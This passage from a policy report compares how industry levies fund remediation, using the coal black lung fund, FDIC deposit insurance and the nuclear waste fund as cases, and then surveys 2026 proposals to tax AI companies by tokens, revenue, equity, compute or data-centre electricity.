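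If sales fall by 5 percent a year and claims arrive 20 years after the harm, the levy on each ton sold today has to cover the harm from 2.8 tons sold 20 years earlier. If sales grow by 5 percent a year, it has to cover the harm from only about 0.4 of a ton. A low levy can therefore look adequate while the industry grows, and the shortage appears only after growth stops.

An industry may well be shrinking by the time the claims arrive. Over twenty years, a competing product can replace the industry's own, as natural gas has partly replaced coal. Evidence of the harm can also put off customers or bring stricter regulation. The companies with the heaviest liabilities may go bankrupt, leaving the others to cover those liabilities.

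Claims do eventually fall as an industry shrinks. In 2018, GAO simulated the black lung fund's finances under the lower tax rates then scheduled. It found that benefits and administrative costs would exceed the fund's revenue by $99 million in 2029 but by only $4 million in 2050. The gap would narrow partly because there would be fewer beneficiaries, but the fund's debt would keep growing.

A government can avoid the problem by charging each ton for the harm it will cause later and saving the money. At 4 percent interest, a fund needs 46 cents today to pay a dollar in 20 years. This requires estimating the harm decades in advance, which is difficult.

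### Deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers when an American bank fails, up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Banks pay for this through a quarterly levy, which the FDIC calls an assessment. The lag between a failure and its costs is short, because the FDIC has to pay out within days and can estimate the loss soon afterwards.

The levy is a percentage of a bank's total assets minus its equity, which is roughly everything the bank has borrowed, including deposits. The percentage depends on risk. For banks with less than $10 billion in assets, the FDIC uses seven financial ratios and examiners' ratings because these help predict whether a bank will fail within three years, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's law firm memo *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026).

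Initial rates for established community banks range from 5 to 32 basis points, or hundredths of a percent, according to the Kansas City Fed. A bank that has borrowed $1 billion would pay between $500,000 and $3.2 million a year. This variation partly answers the complaint that careful firms pay for careless ones.

The fund's accounts for the last quarter of 2025, from the FDIC, follow the balance equation closely:

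| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Opening balance | $150.2 billion |
| Assessments | +$3.0 billion |
| Interest | +$1.2 billion |
| Other gains | +$0.1 billion |
| Operating expenses | −$0.6 billion |
| Closing balance | $153.9 billion |

No bank failed that quarter. By 30 June 2026 the balance had reached $161.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), a bankers' trade publication.

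By law, the FDIC's Deposit Insurance Fund must hold at least 1.35 percent of insured deposits. If it falls below that, the FDIC's board has to adopt a plan to restore it within eight years. The board can change the rates banks pay without asking Congress.

That rule came into play in 2020, though no wave of bank failures had drained the fund. Pandemic stimulus money flowed into bank accounts, so insured deposits grew much faster than the fund, as Hill's *Statement on the Deposit Insurance Fund Restoration Plan Semiannual Update* (2025) explains. By June 2020 the ratio was 1.30 percent. The FDIC responded with *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022), a rule that raised rates by 2 basis points from January 2023. This increased the average rate by 54 percent, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022), and FDIC staff expected it to cost banks about 1 percent of their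 income.

### The bill for the 2023 bank failures

When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, most of their deposits were above the insurance limit. Regulators feared a wider panic, so they protected all depositors, including the uninsured. The FDIC normally has to handle a failure in the way that costs its fund least, but the law allows an exception when the whole banking system is at risk. If regulators use this exception, the FDIC must recover the cost through a special assessment on banks.

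The FDIC collected the money in eight quarterly payments, the last due on 30 March 2026. By then it had lowered its estimate of the loss to $16.7 billion, so it reduced the final payment to match. Travis Hill, then the agency's acting chairman, described the remaining steps in *Interim Final Rule to Amend Special Assessment Collection* (2025). The FDIC will credit banks if a lawsuit over Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company costs less than expected. When it closes the two banks' accounts, probably many years from now, it will charge banks for any shortfall or credit them for any excess.

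The banks had covered the estimated loss three years after the failures, while the black lung fund still owes money for benefits it paid around 1980.

It was hard to decide which banks should pay. The FDIC charged banks according to their uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 and exempted the first $5 billion, so nearly all community banks paid nothing. In his *Statement of Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Special Assessment* (2023), Hill objected that the rescue had mostly helped banks that were losing deposits. Banks that were gaining deposits also had large uninsured deposits, so they would pay heavily for a rescue that helped them least.

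Hill's objection has some merit, but deposit flows during a few weeks of panic also seem a poor basis for a charge. A bank that gained deposits in March 2023 might have lost them if the panic had spread, and its uninsured deposits are a rough measure of how much was at risk.

Deposit insurance is easier to keep solvent than most remediation funds. Insurance makes customers willing to leave deposits with banks, so banks have an interest in keeping the fund sound. The levy base also tends to grow. Even so, the fund's balance fell below zero after the 2008 financial crisis, and the FDIC kept the fund operating by making banks pay three years of assessments in advance.

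### The fund that never paid for a repository

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress charged for future costs in advance, which it had not done for coal. Power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, and in return the Energy Department was to start taking their used reactor fuel by 31 January 1998 and bury it.

In 1987 Congress narrowed the search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, despite the state's fierce objections. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration abandoned the project two years later and Congress stopped funding it. No repository has opened, and more than 90,000 metric tons of used fuel are still at power plants and other temporary sites around the country.

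The companies still paid about $750 million a year. The law required the energy secretary to review the fee every year and propose a change if it was too high or too low. This kind of review worked well in the example above, but here the fee never changed. When state utility regulators and the industry sued, the department defended the fee with an estimate that the fund could end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus.

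In November 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington called that range "so large as to be absolutely useless" for judging the fee. It ordered the department to propose a fee of zero until either the government followed the 1982 law or Congress replaced it. Collection stopped in May 2014.

The balance was then a little over $30 billion. With no fee and almost no spending, interest alone has since raised it to roughly $50 billion.

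Whether that makes the fund solvent depends on what the government still has to do. In 2008 the department estimated that a repository would cost about $96 billion over its whole life, in 2007 prices, with the defence budget paying part of it. A balance of $50 billion may be too small, even though it is many times the fund's current spending.

The fund has also not protected taxpayers. Power companies sued the government for breaking its contracts to take the fuel and have won more than $10 billion in damages. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the Nuclear Waste Fund couldn't pay the damages, so the money comes from general revenue.

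Budget rules were part of the problem. The fees arrived automatically and made the federal deficit look smaller, but spending them required a yearly appropriation that had to compete with other programmes. Opposition in Nevada probably mattered more, and no change to the fee rate or budget rules would have removed it.

A fund's balance is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. The black lung fund pays miners every month despite being deep in debt, while the vaccine fund has a large reserve and a long queue of claimants. The Deposit Insurance Fund has a healthy balance and also pays quickly, usually getting customers their insured deposits by the next business day after a bank fails.

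### Do automatic rate changes survive politics?

Automatic levy cuts have taken effect easily. In *Assessments* (2015), a proposed rule, the FDIC planned for rates to fall once the fund reached 1.15 percent of insured deposits. The fund passed that mark in 2016, and banks began paying less. The coal tax cuts of 2019 and 2022 also took effect because Congress did not extend the higher rates.

Automatic increases have a weaker record. President Bush blocked the 1988 import fee for displaced workers just as it was due to start. The Superfund oil tax does rise with inflation, but by a fraction of a cent a barrel each year, so the industry has little reason to oppose it.

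The FDIC's rates are the best test, because the agency has worked towards two goals. The law sets a minimum reserve ratio of 1.35 percent, and the board sets a long-term target, which *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* (2025) kept at 2 percent for this year. When the FDIC (2022) proposed the higher rates, it said they would stay until the fund reached 2 percent unless the board decided otherwise.

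But in June 2026, with the reserve ratio at 1.43 percent, the FDIC's board proposed cutting rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones. Large banks could get up to one more basis point off by helping the FDIC prepare for their failure. They would get half a basis point for showing that they could assemble within 48 hours the documents a buyer would need, and another half for giving the agency temporary access to their data. This discount is sensible, since a failed bank that is easier to sell should cost the fund less.

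If every large bank earned the full discount, the cuts would total about $4.3 billion a year, more than a third of what banks pay. Bloomberg Government's *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* reports that Hill has said the FDIC is keeping the 2 percent target but will take longer to reach it. The community banks' trade association, ICBA (2026), welcomed the proposal and said its members had pushed for lower rates as soon as the fund reached the legal minimum.

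The cut isn't reckless. The reserve ratio had risen to 1.48 percent by the end of June, according to a release reposted by Compliance Alliance, and at its recent pace the fund would still grow by about $10 billion a year after the cuts if no large bank failed. But the fund is about $57 billion short of its target, and the best time to build a reserve is when few banks are failing. Martin Gruenberg, who ran the FDIC in 2022, made that argument for the earlier increase, warning that a delay might force a larger one when banks could least afford it (statement reposted by Compliance Alliance).

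In *CFPB Director Chopra Issues Statement on Amended Deposit Insurance Fund Restoration Plan*, Rohit Chopra, then a member of the FDIC's board, suggested that rates rise and fall automatically, for instance with bank profits, without a board decision each time. Banks would then pay most when they could best afford it. But the board could still rewrite such a formula, as the 2026 proposal demonstrates.

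Automatic changes seem most likely to last when they are small or when they cut the levy. For larger increases, a legal minimum with a deadline has worked better than a formula, because it forces an agency to act and lets people with the latest figures choose the rate. Even that has limits when the industry is disappearing. In the worked example, a levy that covered each year's costs would reach about $2.65 a ton in year 20 and keep rising. Unless the fund had saved enough while sales were high, companies would eventually stop selling the product or Congress would have to use general revenue.

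## What levies on AI companies have been proposed or enacted?

Congress had not enacted a levy on AI companies by December 2026. Members had introduced several bills and outlined other plans, most meant to fund jobs or give the public a share of AI's profits. The charges already in law are small and fund regulators.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, lists ten taxes on data centres alone, the buildings that house the computers running AI models. It argues for taxing AI partly because the industry pays so little tax now. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

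### A token tax to pay for public jobs

In August 2026 three House Democrats, Greg Casar of Texas, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them. Each company would calculate the tax in two ways and pay the larger amount, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill:

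- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process (tokens are the words or parts of words in which companies measure and bill the use of AI)
- 3 percent of what customers pay for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies

The amount based on revenue is larger whenever a company sells its tokens at market value, but the amount based on the tokens' value can be larger when the company gives many of them away. A company that processes $1 billion worth of tokens but collects only $400 million from customers would owe $20 million based on token value and $12 million based on revenue, so it would pay $20 million.

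Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, on a measure that also counts people who have given up looking for work. Above that, the rates rise by formula. Casar took the idea of an adjustable rate from the federal fee on phone companies, which changes every quarter and subsidises service for poor households (Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*).

All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time and include health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to 20 percent of the fund could go to training each year.

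The tax would at first raise little money compared with the problem it is meant to solve. Every $100 billion of taxable AI sales would raise $3 billion. If a public job costs $75,000 a year with benefits, which is only a guess, that would pay for 40,000 jobs. A million jobs would cost $75 billion a year, which would require a much higher rate or many times more AI sales.

The AI tax's rising rate is a better design than the coal tax's fixed rate, but the Treasury could suspend or adjust the AI tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Mass unemployment might well count as one, and an administration that disliked the tax could then suspend it just when the jobs programme needed the money. President Bush used a similar power to block the 1988 import fee.

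The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) went to two House committees. A fourth Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, has since signed on.

### Half the shares of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the government to collect shares instead of cash. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50 percent of its equity. A company with 1 billion shares would have to issue another billion, so an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. If the company later issued 10 million shares to its staff, it would owe the Treasury 10 million more. A company that underpaid would have to raise the Treasury's stake to 60 percent.

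The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business.

The shares would go into a trust fund in the same chapter of the tax code as the Superfund, black lung and vaccine funds. Seven commissioners would manage it, vote the shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. To prevent capture by the industry, the bill would bar commissioners from owning a stake in an AI company, having worked for one in the previous two years, or joining one for five years after leaving office. They would also have to publish their votes every quarter.

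The rules against political influence are weaker. The president would appoint all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, who often belong to the same party. But no more than four commissioners could share a party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect.

Sanders says the fund could be worth $7 trillion and pay as much as $1,000 a year to everyone in the country (Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026), whose headline mistakenly says "a month"). At that value, the bill's yearly payout of 5 percent of the fund would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

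The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* points out that it doesn't explain how else to raise the cash. Dividends are the obvious source, but unprofitable companies rarely pay them. Congress would also have to appropriate each payout, so the public could go without payments for as long as Congress failed to act, even though the fund would receive its shares automatically.

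Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It went to the Senate Finance Committee and has no cosponsors, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

### Plans from other members of Congress

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centres rather than AI models. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the committee's Democratic staff, suggests taxing operators' gross receipts at "a low single-digit rate". It would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year.

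A company that runs its own chatbot in its own data centre has no separate receipts from that centre. For the largest operators, the staff would therefore estimate minimum receipts for each centre, based on its running costs plus a profit margin, and tax that amount if it exceeded actual receipts. This rule might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets. It would also cover any centre that did more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

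Most operators would pay less on older buildings. If $1 million of a centre's $5 million in assets dated from before 2024, the tax would fall by 20 percent. The staff did not settle how the money would be used and asked for comments, though Wyden's priority is direct help for people harmed by AI's economic effects. They promised a draft bill in the autumn.

Brian Schatz of Hawaii was working on a tax on AI companies' revenue in February 2026, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The tax would pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and help state and local governments hire displaced workers. Companies could not deduct it from their taxable income. That would avoid a problem with the vaccine tax, for which the Treasury credits the fund with less than companies pay.

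Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use and spending the money on workers (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers, financed by a contribution from AI companies. He has not said how much they would pay or whether the contribution would be a tax (Bloomberg Government, *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026).

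Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has introduced a bill that would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, ten times the old nuclear waste fee. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*).

| Sponsor | What the levy falls on | Rate | Use of the money | Stage reached |
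|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tokens or sales of AI services | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Public jobs and training | Introduced August 2026, in committee |
| Sanders | Companies with over $200 million of AI receipts | 50% of equity | Payments to the public and public services | Introduced June 2026, in committee |
| Salinas | Data centres' electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, hazardous waste cleanup, infrastructure | Introduced August 2026 |
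| Wyden | Data centres' gross receipts | Low single digits | Open, with priority for people AI harms economically | White paper, August 2026 |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue | Progressive, no figures | Retraining and public hiring | Plan, February 2026 |
| Warren | AI companies, partly by energy use | None given | Workers | Call for a tax |
| Kelly | Contribution from AI companies | None given | Workers | Proposal for a fund |

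The bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Semafor reported strong interest in AI legislation among House Democrats, whose party won both houses in November 2026. A levy would still need President Trump's signature. Trump told reporters in June that AI companies should be "giving back something to the public", but did not propose a tax.

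In June 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed a data centre fee that would have raised $582 million in fiscal 2027 and $1.2 billion the year after, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. The governor backed a rival plan from the House of Delegates that did not include the fee.

### What the companies have proposed

AI companies have been unusually willing to discuss taxing themselves. In June 2026, when unemployment was 4.3 percent, Anthropic published a policy paper with responses to three levels of unemployment: 5 percent, 10 percent and an "unprecedented" level that it did not define. For the highest level, the paper listed basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher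 capital gains tax could pay for a basic income.

Amodei has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, the same as the starting rate on sales in Casar's bill. In an April 2026 report, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. It also suggested higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or new taxes on automated labour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders to discuss a public stake in the company and agreed that the public should have one.

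These statements do not commit anyone to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes and ownership plans in Congress. Most of the companies' ideas would take effect only after heavy job losses, or would fall on investors and businesses in general. Their support may still be sincere, but the test will be whether they lobby for or against a particular rate.

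Anthropic has committed $200 million of its own money to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, including trials of policies it considers promising. This resembles the donations gambling companies used to make in Britain, because the company decides how much to give and has a stake in the findings.

### Charges already in law

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is the closest thing to an AI levy in American law. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers, and charges them for the office's costs. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can judge whether the charge pays for enough inspectors.

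The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the cost of supervising them. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act caps the yearly fee at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income. A company with a profit of €1 billion would pay at most €500,000, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. The fee is not a charge on AI, but if the EU used the same formula for AI developers, it would exempt unprofitable ones however much supervision they needed.

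Both charges make companies pay for their own supervision, but neither builds a reserve for people who get hurt. The FDIC's assessments on banks, by contrast, fund a reserve that protects depositors.

### What would the money be for?

ITEP, a tax research institute, identifies three possible aims for AI taxes: sharing wealth more fairly, dealing with AI's specific harms, and giving the public a stake in the companies. Most of the proposals focus on sharing wealth, giving the public a stake, or helping displaced workers.

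| Purpose | Proposals and laws |
|---|---|
| Jobs and retraining | Casar, Schatz, Warren, Kelly, probably Wyden |
| Shared wealth | Sanders, OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, parts of Anthropic's paper |
| Local and environmental costs | Salinas, Virginia's Senate |
| Oversight | RAISE Act, EU platform fees |
| Compensation for injuries | None |
| Safety research | None |

Two other proposals also belong in the second row. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend" for the public. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed a token tax that would pay into a sovereign wealth fund.

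Salinas's bill is the only one in the table that would pay for remediation in the ordinary sense, and it would fund the cleanup of hazardous waste, not of harm done by AI models. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has suggested an AI version of Superfund, but none of these bills adopts it. Sanders's commission would have to consider public safety when voting its shares, which could influence companies' behavior but would not fund research.

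The gap probably exists partly because many more voters worry about losing jobs to AI than about being injured by it. Ramzanali cites a poll by Working Families Power, a progressive group, in which 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers. The question's wording encourages agreement, but the result suggests why sponsors begin with jobs.

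### Who counts as an AI company?

Critics of these taxes say nobody can define what would be taxed. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the conservative American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?" He also doubts that anyone can reliably define a token. Casar replies that taxing tokens or revenue, whichever is larger, leaves a company little to gain by redefining a token.

Deciding which companies should pay is harder. Sanders's bill covers any business "engaged in activities related to" AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, though news reports often describe it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Infrastructure includes chips, computers, storage and network equipment bound for an AI data centre. A company that sells network switches for these data centres could therefore owe half its shares even if it has never trained a model.

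The government would take shares only in Amazon's AI business after the split, so Axios overstated the effect on Amazon when it warned that the government would own half of everything from Amazon to Nvidia. But Amazon could not keep the AI business as a subsidiary, because the bill bars any company with other interests from holding it. Axios compares the split to separating online from offline business in 1998, when the two were about to merge. Amazon would have to decide within 90 days whether, for example, its product recommendation software belongs to its shop or to its AI company.

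The other proposals draw the line in different places:

| Business | Sanders | Casar | Wyden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to its own large AI model | Yes | Yes | Only if it operates data centres |
| Makes chips for AI data centres | Yes | Only if it also sells AI models | Only if it operates data centres |
| Makes factory robots that use AI | Yes | No | No |
| Bank using a free AI model to cut staff | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
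| Runs large new data centres for ordinary cloud storage | Only if they count as AI data centres | No | Yes |

The table assumes that each company is above the size limits. Wyden's plan mostly avoids having to define AI, but it would tax some companies that have little to do with it. His staff admit that their basic definition is too broad, and they would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments and small local operators.

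Casar's bill covers the bank through a rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys such a model owes the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs". Without this rule, companies could avoid the tax by switching to free models. But the rule requires the government to establish why a company adopted a model, and the bank could say it wanted to serve customers faster. Trade Adjustment Assistance investigators struggled for decades with a similar question about imports.

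### Other objections and the sponsors' replies

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for choosing a tax before deciding what it should achieve. The criticism fits Wyden, whose staff designed the tax before asking how to spend the revenue, and Kelly, whose fund has a purpose but no source of income. It fits Casar less well, because his bill ties the tax rate to unemployment and the revenue to jobs.

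Other economists would rather tax the profits from AI in the usual way. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax* for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a tax on revenue applies whether or not a company can afford it. In Michel's example, a data centre has revenue of $220 million and a pre-tax profit of $33 million. A 3 percent tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80 percent of profit, the company would have nothing left.

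Santa Clara is the extreme case among the 12 places Michel examined, and most of the burden there comes from existing taxes. Wyden has not fixed a rate, and at 1 percent the tax would take about 7 percent of the profit. Michel is still right that a tax on receipts burdens the least profitable operators most, and these may not be the large companies Wyden has in mind. Casar answers the general argument by saying that AI companies may not show a profit until long after employers have replaced their workers, so a profits tax would come too late.

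Some critics expect investment to move abroad. Tax Foundation analysts say that Wyden's plan to end tax breaks would not affect data centres outside the United States. His staff have worked out how to tax data centres in space, but concede that foreign centres serving American customers need more thought.

Casar accepts that a tax might slow the adoption of AI and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. He responds to the question of competition with China by saying he is "not interested in a race to the bottom", which explains his priorities but not how much business a 3 percent tax would drive away.

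The objection to Sanders's bill is different, because the government would own a half stake in companies it regulates. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that it could not stay neutral while buying from, taxing and investigating them (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). A safety rule that cut a company's value would also cut the fund's value and the public's yearly payments.

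Supporters have a stronger case that the tax is legal than that the government could stay neutral. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. The decision supports collecting a tax in something other than money. But the shells gave Maryland no votes in the oyster companies and no reason to want their profits to rise.

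## What could an AI levy be charged on?

Revenue from AI services is probably the best base for a levy that pays for harm. Companies already record what customers pay them, and a percentage levy stays the same share of the price as AI gets cheaper. The main weakness of this base is that a company's revenue is a poor guide to the harm its products do.

A levy's base is the quantity the government charges it on, such as tons of coal or doses of vaccine. For AI, the main candidates are tokens, computing power used to train models, revenue, data centres' electricity use, and equity (shares in the companies).

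| Base | Can the government measure it? | Will the income last? | How could companies avoid it? | Does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per token | Partly, because companies count tokens differently and can hide some | Yes, but the fee weighs more as prices fall | Run a downloaded model | Roughly, if harm rises with use |
| Training compute | Mostly, from cloud companies' records | Uncertain, because better methods need less computing | Train abroad | Only for dangers that begin when a model exists |
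| Percentage of revenue | Yes, unless AI is part of a larger product | Yes, while sales hold up | Use AI in-house or relabel products | Weakly |
| Data-centre electricity | Yes, by meter | Probably, though chips become more efficient | Build in another state or country | Closely for power bills, hardly for injuries |
| Equity | Yes, by counting shares | As long as the companies prosper | Restructure to fall outside the definition | No |

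### The trouble with a fixed fee per token

Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens and sells 100 trillion tokens in a year. A year or two later, its price has fallen to $1 per million and it sells 15 times as many tokens.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Levy of 10 cents per million tokens | $10 million (1% of revenue) | $150 million (10% of revenue) |
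| Levy of 1% of revenue | $10 million | $15 million |

Revenue has grown by half, but the bill under the fixed fee has grown 15-fold without any vote in Congress. If the company's profit margin was below 10 percent, it would have to raise its prices or make a loss.

Prices could plausibly fall that far in about a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If token prices fell 13-fold a year from $10, a 10-cent levy would equal the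 whole price in under two years.

Token prices may not fall that fast, because customers can spend their savings on newer, better models. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later, and Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to market costs. Even if prices fell only 4.7-fold a year, the 10-cent levy would rise from 1 percent of the price to 10 percent in about 18 months.

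The coal tax had the opposite problem, because inflation eroded its fixed rates. Congress would have to keep cutting a token fee to hold it at the same share of the price, and companies would lobby over every cut. A cap like the coal tax's, set at 4.4 percent of the price, could partly solve this. The company in the example would then owe $66 million instead of $150 million.

A percentage levy has a weakness too, because its revenue may not keep up with injuries. The company in the example sells 15 times as many tokens, but a 1 percent levy raises only 50 percent more. If injuries rose in step with tokens, the fund would have a tenth as much money per injury. Injuries would probably rise more slowly, since an AI agent can use many tokens on a programming task that endangers nobody. The possible shortfall is still a good reason to let an agency reset the percentage every year, as bank regulators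 can.

A small percentage of revenue would raise a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue (the current pace of sales extended over a full year) of about $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. One percent of that would be $1 billion, enough to cover the vaccine fund's spending in fiscal 2025 three times over.

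But officials would struggle to forecast the income. Forecasters with the best track records had expected those two companies to reach $90 billion only by the end of 2026. Todd expected $225 billion for the leading companies by then, and now thinks that may have been too high.

### Counting tokens and finding AI revenue

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax but accept that tokens are not a standard unit. Each model uses a tokenizer, software that splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The count also varies by language, so a fixed fee per token could charge people different amounts for the same message.

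Some models also produce hidden "reasoning" tokens that the user never sees. A dishonest company could charge its customers for every token and report fewer to the government. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks, each for use if the previous one fails:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares its own logs with the AI company's report.
2. The government charges a standard amount for a typical use of that kind of model, much as Norway has done with oil companies.
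3. Outside auditors inspect how the model generates its output.

The first two checks depend on unsolved technical problems, so for now auditors would need inside access, which companies may resist to protect their trade secrets. The first check is also weak when the company that makes the model owns the data centre, because it would be auditing itself.

The token tax that Irwin and colleagues describe is a percentage of what the company bills for tokens, not a fixed amount per token. A 10 percent tax on $1 of tokens is 10 cents, however many tokens the dollar buys. This makes the tax much easier to administer, because the government can check invoices instead of counting tokens.

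AI revenue is also hard to measure when AI is only part of a product. A company that sells office software with a built-in assistant for $100 could claim that the assistant accounts for $5 of the price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) suggests, as one option, relying on companies' own marketing, so that a company that advertises an AI product pays the tax on it. This gives companies a reason not to exaggerate how much AI they use. They could also stop advertising it, but they might lose customers.

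### Computing power and electricity

A levy could be charged on training compute, the number of calculations a company performs to build a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses training compute as a rough sign of how capable and risky a model is. Faivre and Cen argue that taxing an early stage like training makes sense when the harm would be hard to reverse, such as when a company releases a powerful model without safeguards.

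But a levy on training doesn't account for what happens when people use the model. It could also discourage useful work, because most companies that build products on someone else's model train it further to suit their purpose. If every round of training carried a charge, more of them would use the model unchanged.

Computing power also becomes a poorer measure of AI as the technology improves. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes 1,000 tokens of website code. If its developer halves the calculations this takes, a levy on calculations also falls by half, though the code is worth as much and replaces as much human work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a similar gap across the industry: the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

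A levy on compute spending could still raise a lot of money. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that pace, a 1 percent charge would raise about $400 million a year from one company, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on compute in 2023.

A related idea is to tax a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Leahey, a tax lawyer and columnist, compares this to Alaska's tax on each barrel of oil, arguing that a model extracts value from human knowledge. Leahey suggests a rate in the millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects it to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. But at a millionth of a penny, a model with a trillion parameters would owe only $10,000. Raising $10 million from it would take a thousandth of a penny per parameter, which would give companies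 a strong reason to build smaller models.

Electricity is much easier to measure, because utilities already meter it. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a levy of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $8.8 million. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in America, according to Faivre and Cen.

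A levy on electricity use fits the harm of higher household power bills well. AEP Ohio, a utility, told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A levy could pay for refunds or a stronger grid. Ohio's regulators have tried a more direct method, requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less.

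An electricity levy would be a strange way to compensate people injured by a chatbot, because a data centre that stores family photographs would pay the same rate as one that runs chatbots. Charging only for electricity used for AI would mean deciding, for example, whether to count the electricity behind a search engine when its results later help to train a model.

### Collecting shares

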